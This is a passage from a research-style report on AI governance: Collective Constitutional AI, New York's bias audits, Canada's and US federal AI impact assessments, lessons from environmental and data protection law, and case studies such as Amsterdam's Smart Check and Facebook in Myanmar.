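Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project announced an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI in October 2023 and described it in a paper the following year. In Anthropic's training method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles in a constitution. Later, an AI judge compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows a principle better. The model learns to give more answers like the ones picked, so changing the principles should change its answers.

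The American participants were roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 short statements about how an AI should behave and cast over 38,000 votes. The software identified two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept statements that had broad support in both. They then merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions for the AI judge.

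The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe good behaviour to aim for rather than bad behaviour to avoid.

The researchers trained one small model on each constitution and compared them:

| Test | Result |
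| --- | --- |
| Language and mathematics | About equal |
| People's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness | About equal |
| Political opinions | Similar |
| Stereotypes in nine areas, including race, gender and disability | Less bias in the model trained on the public's principles |
| Contentious requests | The public's model more often recast the subject positively, where the other refused |

The test for stereotypes uses questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text. For example, the text might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them is forgetful. The correct answer is "can't tell", and a model counts as biased if it tends to pick the answer that fits the stereotype.

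This experiment is the best evidence that public input can change a model, and the change did not make the model less capable. OpenAI's collective alignment work is weaker evidence because it changed the company's written rules but did not compare models trained on the old and new versions. The experiment also had a small but lasting effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research.

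It is harder to say that participation caused the improvement. The two constitutions differed in content as well as authorship, and only the content affects training. If Anthropic's own staff had written the same line about disability, it would have had the same effect on the model. But they had not written it, which is a reasonable argument for asking the public. A second list by a different group of employees would have been a useful comparison, since any new list might add something good. The researchers also seem to have trained only one model on each list, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

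They made many choices, including which statements to remove as irrelevant and how to reword the rest. Their rule for selecting statements can also overlook small minorities, as a majority vote can. It protects a large group from being outvoted by another large group, but people who stammer would be a small minority in both. A statement that mattered only to them would be selected only if many other people supported it, as happened with the principle on disability.

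### Comparisons with other paid testers

A developer with a limited budget needs to know whether affected people find more problems than equally well-paid testers of no particular background. STAR comes closest to testing this. Affected people did not find more when attacking the model, but all the testers had been told where to look. The Korean study, the workshops on erasure and the public exercises included no such comparison.

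A fair comparison would give both groups the same product, pay, training and time, and would not tell them which harms to look for. For the interview tool, one group might be 30 people who had struggled to find work for various reasons, and the other might be 30 people recruited without regard to background. Judges who did not know who had reported each fault would decide whether it was real and how serious it was. The judges would have to include people from the affected groups, since STAR shows that the choice of judge changes the result. The researchers should then look at the faults that only one group found. The total number of faults each group found matters less, because one report about pauses could be more important than 20 about confusing buttons.

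A useful third group would be ordinary testers who first read a short guide written by affected people. If these testers did as well as the affected people, a developer could learn from a few well-paid advisers and spare many others the distress that the Korean participants reported. Worse results would be strong evidence for involving affected people directly.

No study covered here measured whether developers are more likely to fix a fault when the people it affects report it. Developers might take such a report more seriously, or they might dismiss it as one person's complaint and trust the professional tester. A company could test this by sending its engineers the same confirmed faults with and without a note on who found them, then checking six months later which ones they had fixed.

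## What happened where assessments were mandatory

Researchers running an experiment can make sure that somebody does the assessment, but a law relies on organisations to do it themselves, including those that would rather not. Mandatory schemes in New York City, the Canadian government and US federal agencies have run long enough to leave a record, while those in the EU and Colorado have none. The three schemes with a record put the main duty on organisations that use AI, not on the developers that sell it to them, and let each organisation judge whether its own system is covered.

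### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bans employers in the city from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. A bias audit is much narrower than an impact assessment. It compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and leaves out other groups, other kinds of harm and any plan for dealing with harms.

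The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If an interview tool passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. The law also does not cover disability, so an audit would not detect the penalty for stammering.

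For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

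### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, so we can't conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking it. The city defined this phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. If the supermarket chain treats the interview score as one of three equal factors, it needs no audit. A rival that uses the same tool but gives the score the most weight does need one, though applicants can't see the difference.

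An employer with no audit on its website might therefore have no such tool, have one that it considers exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit and be hiding it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The 5% figure is the share of employers that visibly complied, but nobody knows how many were required to comply.

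The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The law evidently changed that company's behaviour, but its applicants are better off only if the people who replaced the tool are fairer than the tool was.

Some employers are probably hiding audits. In a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because publishing a poor impact ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit much more expensive than the fine. A single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer sees a one-in-twenty chance of paying the full amount, the expected cost is about $27,000.

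### What the published audits contain

The audits that Wright and colleagues found were nearly all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This fits the suspicion that employers with bad results do not publish them, but does not prove it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits published up to early November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and 53% of the audits collected had at least one ratio below 0.8. This last figure conflicts less with the finding from the smaller collection than it appears to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is below 0.8.

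Many of the figures are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the interview tool assessed 100 women and passed 40, but another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33. If all 20 were women and the tool passed them, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5. If the men's selection rate was 0.5, the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

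Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits measured almost nothing. The law lets auditors use invented test data when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit containing little or none of its own data. For example, an applicant to a supermarket chain might read an audit based mostly on how a bank used the tool.

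The duty to repeat the audit also seems to have had limited effect. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*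 reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

Complaints would be rare even with a perfect hotline, since applicants often do not know that software scored them.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning issues such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results. The 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers that had already published audits, so the city had not checked any employers that had posted nothing.

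The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to look for violations proactively, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect stronger enforcement. Without proactive checks, though, an employer that posts nothing still faces little risk of a penalty.

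### How Canada scores a system

Canada's scheme is closer to a full impact assessment. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as those about visas or benefits. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated in May 2026, sets out the scoring.

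| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up its risk points. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

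For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps organise work on Employment Insurance claims lists a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. On the current scale, the risk score is 18% of the maximum of 169, and the mitigation score is 38% of the maximum of 77, which is too low for the deduction. The system was rated Level I, so it needed no peer review, no analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics, and no notice to the people affected. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so older scores may correspond to slightly different percentages.

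The deduction can change whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose a department wants to use the interview tool for a riskier purpose, hiring staff. It reports that the tool affects people's livelihoods, uses personal information and cannot produce full explanations of its scores. These and other answers add up to 92 risk points, or 54%, which puts the tool at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, just over 80%, the risk score falls to 78, or 46%. That puts the tool at Level II, where the software may make the decision alone.

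The deduction makes some sense, because a well-managed system is probably less dangerous, but a department can get it without consulting anyone. Consultations are worth only ten of the 77 points, so a department that held none could still score 87%.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. A department that has never checked whether the interview tool works for disabled applicants could therefore get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem.

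### What Canada's public record shows

Canadian departments must publish their final assessments on a government website, which makes Canada's record easier to study than New York's. But in April 2024, four years after the requirement began, only about 20 assessments were public. That month, Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario launched a register of 303 automated tools that Canadian government bodies had used or tested.

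Some of the 303 tools needed no assessment because they were only trials, did not affect decisions about people, or predated the requirement. As in New York, the gap therefore does not measure how many departments broke the rules. A public register that the government launched in late 2025 lists over 400 AI systems, but it also includes many that need no assessment.

There is at least one clear case of a missing assessment. In 2021 *The Globe and Mail* reported that the Department of National Defence had used two AI services to evaluate candidates for executive jobs, as part of a campaign to increase diversity, without completing the required impact assessment.

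Outside consultation seems to be a weak point. The official instructions tell departments to involve their lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists, who all work for the government. They mention clients and the groups that represent them only in a list of subjects the department should collect information on before it starts. The questionnaire does ask who was consulted, whether they raised concerns and how the department will respond. From Level II upward, the department also needs a peer review, but the reviewer can be a government expert and need not represent anyone affected.

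Responsible AI Lab complains that what happens after deployment gets too little attention. That is only partly fair to Canada's tool, because departments must update the questionnaire on a schedule once the system is running.

Publishing the assessments has had one practical benefit. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads them to learn how the immigration department's algorithms may affect his clients. He has a reason to look for mistakes and the skill to act on them, and people like him rarely see the assessments that companies keep in their own files.

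### The rules for US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the current American rules in April 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo that contains them, applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing or healthcare.

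Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose and expected benefits;
- the quality of the data and whether it suits the purpose;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce them;
- costs and savings;
- a schedule for reassessment;
- comments from an independent reviewer;
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

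The last two items are unusually strong. The reviewer must not have worked on the system, and the official must receive the reviewer's comments before signing, so it is hard to hide criticism from the official. However, the reviewer works for the same agency. Agencies must also give users and the public a way to comment "where appropriate", and take these comments into account.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. The Biden administration had issued similar rules in March 2024. Under those rules, OMB gave one-year extensions to 206 uses of AI, partly because impact assessments were unfinished, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, a post by the auditing company BABL AI.

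### How many assessments agencies completed

Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI. The combined 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses, 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses, including tools for summarising clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres (Government Executive, 2026).

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of the government's file, counts how many of the 445 have each safeguard.

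| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Only 8% of the high-impact uses had a finished impact assessment, but a blank field does not prove that the agency skipped the work. Many of the 445 were not yet in use, so their assessments were not yet due. Agencies also began publishing their inventories in January, before the deadline, and the combined file may not include later updates.

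Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a fairer figure by counting only systems already in use. More than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some of the required risk information. A system counts even if only one field is empty, so this figure still measures how completely agencies report. Agencies have reported poorly before. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information about their AI.

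### What agencies did at the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the technology news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the April 2026 deadline. Some had stopped some uses of AI because of it. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems in use, and retired another four or returned them to development.

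This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the New York or Canadian record, because the agencies had to choose between doing the required work and giving up the system. It doesn't show that the abandoned systems were harmful, since an agency might drop a useful but minor tool to avoid the paperwork.

Other agencies complied less fully. NASA said that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact systems. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which together had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, had not posted updates. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph and identify people. A partial government shutdown had disrupted Homeland Security for more than 50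 days, though the department had known about the deadline for a year.

An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system around the deadline, and the Department of Energy did it with two office assistants. These may have been sensible corrections. Brookings matched AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

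FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies ruled another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that the test for high-impact uses could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover many more systems, including some trivial ones, but would leave less room for argument.

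The official way to avoid the requirements is a waiver, which agencies have hardly used. FedScoop found one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was not classed as high-impact. A waiver requires a written risk assessment and the personal approval of the agency's chief AI officer, who must certify it again every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to report waivers. Reclassifying a system as not high-impact takes less effort and removes all the requirements, and small pilot projects are largely exempt anyway, so the scarcity of waivers doesn't show that agencies are complying.

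### Environmental assessments

Environmental assessment has been used for more than 50 years, and its effect on decisions has been real but modest. In a 2004 review of the research, Cashmore and colleagues concluded that it had limited influence on whether authorities approved projects and how developers designed them. One reason was that officials often treated it as a separate exercise instead of part of the decision. In a 1997 study of the first 25 years of the US law, the federal Council on Environmental Quality found that agencies sometimes consulted the public after they had in effect made up their minds.

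The best-known successes involve courts. In 1970, a federal judge blocked construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, partly because the government had not properly assessed its effects. The oil companies had planned to bury nearly all of the pipeline. Government scientists warned that hot oil would thaw the frozen ground and could break the pipe. By the time construction began, the design had changed, and about half of the pipeline now stands above ground. The scientists might have won the argument without a court case, but the delay gave them time to make their case. Congress ended the litigation in 1973 by authorising the pipeline.

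Courts can make an agency redo a poor assessment, but they cannot make it choose the less harmful option. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". In 2025 it told judges to defer more to agencies on what an assessment should cover, which weakens this check.

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) explains how a law that only required agencies to write environmental assessments could still affect decisions at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. The agencies had to hire environmental specialists to write the assessments, and managers listened to these specialists partly because outside groups could read the documents and sue. The specialists and the outside groups would each have had less influence without the other.

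Agencies also change projects to avoid a full assessment. US law requires one only if a project will have significant effects, so an agency may promise enough mitigation to bring the effects below that threshold. In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen saw this as an important benefit of the law but noted that agencies seldom checked afterwards whether the mitigation had worked. Canada's 15% deduction creates a similar incentive for AI and would have the same weakness if nobody checked the promised measures.

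An experiment in India offers stronger evidence on who should do the checking. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that it was within the limits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some of 473 plants for a new system. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone else would repeat some of their measurements. They became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

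The Indian auditors measured pollution at working factories, so the experiment did not test impact assessments. The audits closely resemble New York's bias audits, which employers or vendors also pay for. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeated measurements mattered most.

### Data protection assessments

Data protection assessments are closer to AI assessments, but the evidence on them consists mostly of individual cases. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared two US agencies that wanted to put radio chips in travel documents and were required by the same law to assess the effects on privacy. The State Department's assessment of its electronic passports was very short and dealt with few of the risks. The Department of Homeland Security examined its own plan much more thoroughly. Bamberger and Mulligan credited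 its privacy office, which had expert staff, some independence and a leader with status in the department. The study compared only two agencies, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

In Britain, South Wales Police wrote a data protection assessment before using live face recognition on crowds. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force stopped using the software and later resumed with new policies. It and London's Metropolitan Police also commissioned independent tests, which found no significant difference between demographic groups at the setting the police use, but more false matches for Black people at looser settings. The assessment had not produced this information, which emerged only after Ed Bridges, a member of the public,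 pursued a lawsuit for about two years.

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app in 2023. That October, Britain's Information Commissioner provisionally found that the company had not properly assessed the risks to users, particularly children, and warned that Snap might have to stop offering the chatbot in the country. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The intervention clearly improved the assessment, but there is much less public evidence about whether it made the chatbot safer for children.

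### What goes with effect

| Scheme | What the public can see | Who checks | Consequence of a missing or poor assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Summary on the employer's website | Auditor paid by the employer or vendor | Fine of up to $1,500 a day; tool may not be used without an audit |
| Canada | Full results on a government website | Peer reviewer from Level II; Treasury Board approves Level IV | No fines |
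| US federal agencies | Entries in an inventory | Reviewer inside the agency | Agency must stop using the system |
| US environmental law | Full assessment, with public comments on drafts | Other agencies, the public and courts | Court can block the project until the agency redoes the assessment |
| EU data protection law | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses | Regulator, if serious risk remains | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover; regulator can ban the use |

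Publication helps when outsiders can use what is published. The Canadian immigration lawyer and the American environmental groups had a motive and a forum to object. In New York, requiring publication may have backfired, because employers could be sued if they published a bad result and faced little risk if they hid it. A central register would reduce this problem, since a missing entry is easier to spot than a missing web page. It would work only if employers also had to register the tools they consider exempt and explain why.

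The reviewer's independence seems to matter more than the length of the form. The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for this. For AI, a city could collect a fee from every employer that uses hiring software and assign the auditors itself. The auditors would also need access to the developer's system, which an employer often cannot provide.

Penalties have little effect if nobody looks for violations. New York's fines are large enough to worry a small employer, but the city found only one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed. Smaller fines with random inspections would probably achieve more.

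The power to stop a project is the one most clearly linked to changed decisions, as with the Alaska pipeline and the AI systems that US agencies gave up. It is also the easiest to abuse, because opponents can use a flawed assessment to delay a project that would do more good than harm. The AI schemes mostly avoid this problem by leaving the decision with the organisation that wants to use the system.

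These conditions tend to occur together, and there are too few schemes to separate their effects. Lessons from environmental assessments apply only partly to AI. People who live beside a planned road know about it and can organise, while applicants rejected by the interview tool don't know one another and may not know that the tool exists. A pipeline is hard to alter once built, so assessing it beforehand is especially valuable. But a developer can change an AI system every week, so a court or regulator that approved the first version would need to keep checking later ones.

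## Cases that test the charge of ethics-washing

Critics of AI companies often argue that they assess and consult in order to look responsible, then release what they had planned to release anyway. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Developers adopt practices that outsiders can see and that cost little.
2. The people who assess a system or take part in testing it have no power over its release.
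3. The results stay private, so outsiders cannot check what became of them.
4. The practice therefore earns trust, or keeps regulators away, without changing any decisions.

There is decent evidence for the first three steps. Meta, for example, has made its reviews cheaper by having software do most of the first pass. Only 11% of Kallina and colleagues' respondents involved outsiders in order to give affected people some control. Even the US government did not publish a red-teaming report it had finished.

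But the fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A panel without a veto can still persuade a manager, and an engineer can fix a fault that the public never hears about. It is also unclear how much trust these practices earn. Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 participatory AI projects in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* and suggest that people who take part may come to trust a system more. They doubt that this trust spreads far beyond the participants, which would make participation an inefficient way to win over the public.

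### Where the charge comes from

Sloane and colleagues applied the term "participation-washing" to machine learning in 2020. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Consultation tends to be short and on the designers' terms. Participation as justice requires long relationships in which the designers give up some power. They worry that companies will do the first two and take credit for the third.

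Van Geuns (2025) puts the charge more strongly in *Beyond the Façade*, describing advisory councils and public forums as "window dressing". He complains that organisations count how many people they consulted but don't measure whether the input had any effect. He wants affected communities to be able to halt a system. The essay states the charge clearly but offers little evidence for it, since it names no particular company or consultation.

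Decades earlier, Lauren Edelman and other sociologists had described something similar in employment law, in research summed up in her book *Working Law* (2016). American employers responded to vague laws against discrimination by writing policies and setting up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, some of which did little for employees. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. The same could happen with AI if courts or regulators accept a completed assessment as proof of care without reading it closely.

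Some such structures do have an effect, though. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making a particular person or committee responsible for the results did much more. The employers chose their own programmes, so this was not an experiment. Still, the findings suggest that a company's impact assessments will have more effect if somebody's job depends on what happens afterwards.

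### Selbst's reply

The best-developed reply is Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), which accepts much of the criticism. Selbst expects companies to use their discretion to weaken any duty to assess, because they want to profit and avoid lawsuits. One aim of such a duty is to make companies think about social effects early and reduce them, and he doubts that the law can fully achieve this in the short term. The other is to produce records of what companies tested and decided, which lawmakers can learn from even if many are poor.

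Selbst also thinks assessments can gradually change companies from the inside. A firm that has to write them needs people who know how, and those people bring professional standards. Taylor found this at the US Army Corps of Engineers, where environmental specialists hired to write assessments gained influence over projects.

This reply works better for legal duties than for voluntary assessments. If a company keeps its records private, lawmakers learn nothing from them, leaving only the argument about expertise and norms. That argument is hard to disprove, since defenders can always say that the norms need more time. It would be more persuasive if they set a deadline, for example by predicting that within five years more teams will change or drop products after an assessment.

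### Why conflicts are the best test

Most assessments can't help settle the dispute, because even a company that consults only for show will probably agree to cheap changes that improve its product and refuse only costly ones. The informative cases are therefore those where a finding or objection conflicted with what the organisation wanted to do.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to decide which applications for welfare benefits needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share of justified ones.

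Amsterdam took almost every precaution available. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, mentions assessments of the tool's effects on data protection and human rights, and a separate AI impact assessment. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

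In late 2021, city staff presented the tool to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It objected to particular variables, such as year of birth, and to using an algorithm at all, which it considered disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

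That May, the city found that its first model was biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures, which depend heavily on how bias is measured.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
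| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and Dutch applicants worse on the third. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted past cases in the training data according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

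The Participation Council had asked whether the burden was justified at all, and equalising it did not answer that question. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had a similar objection. He also pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly rose, and the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing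 because it breaks down the pilot's results, although Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run the calculations.

Staff wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The city council backed him in April 2024. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

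The city did change its plan, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole process was for show. But the Participation Council probably deserves only part of the credit. Its advice changed the variables within months, while the project it wanted to stop continued for another 20 months. The pilot's poor results and politics better explain why the project ended. In 2021, the Dutch government had fallen over a national scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefits fraud. Political scandals are a greater concern for an alderman than for a company's head of product.

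The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The official reason was an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and the decision does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A new advisory council has since replaced it, with at most 12 seats, of which at least six must go to benefit recipients or their representatives (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

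It is unclear whether applicants are better off. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory too.

### Microsoft's facial analysis tools

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop selling software that guessed people's emotions, gender, age and some other traits from their faces. It closed the software to new customers immediately and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. Microsoft kept the technology for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people.

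Microsoft (2022) explained the withdrawal in a post the same day. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, that guesses about emotion from faces may not work equally well across regions and groups, and that the technology threatens privacy. Microsoft presented the withdrawal as part of aligning its face service with the new version of its Responsible AI Standard, which requires a system to be a valid solution to the problem it addresses. The post does not mention an impact assessment of the product.

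Microsoft alone made the decision, which has several other possible explanations. Activists and academics had criticised this kind of software for years (Hill, 2022, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*). Amazon and Meta had already cut back their own use of facial recognition (SiliconANGLE, 2022), so Microsoft risked less by following them. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told VentureBeat that Microsoft may have had no control over how customers used the tools.

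The timing somewhat supports Microsoft's account. Gender Shades embarrassed the company over its gender classifier in 2018, but it kept selling the feature for four more years, until it rewrote its rules. If bad publicity had been the only cause, an earlier withdrawal would have made more sense. But a company launching new rules has an obvious reason to announce a sacrifice on the same day. Microsoft also didn't say how much money the features made, so it is hard to tell how big the sacrifice was.

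The same post describes a clearer effect of an internal review of a product that imitates a person's voice. Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses review led it to restrict who could buy the product, define acceptable uses, and add technical checks that the speaker had taken part. These limits presumably lost it some customers. The evidence is still the company's own account, but it does link specific changes to a specific review.

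### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook commissioned its Myanmar assessment after the violence, so the assessment could not have prevented it. BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, produced the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) between May and September that year. Its staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people, including activists, civil society groups and government representatives. Facebook paid, but BSR had the final say over the text.

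The people BSR consulted mostly thought Facebook had adequate rules but did not enforce them. They wanted more staff who understood the country. Local groups had been reporting dangerous posts themselves, and one person said it felt "as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us". BSR recommended better enforcement, a human rights policy, regular public reports and preparations for the 2020 election. However, the assessment's scope did not include judging whether Facebook's existing policies worked.

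Facebook published the report that November. In an accompanying post, Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, a product policy manager at the company, conceded that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. He listed several improvements:

- Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages.
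- It had begun removing misinformation that might contribute to imminent violence.
- In the third quarter of 2018, it had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on before anyone reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

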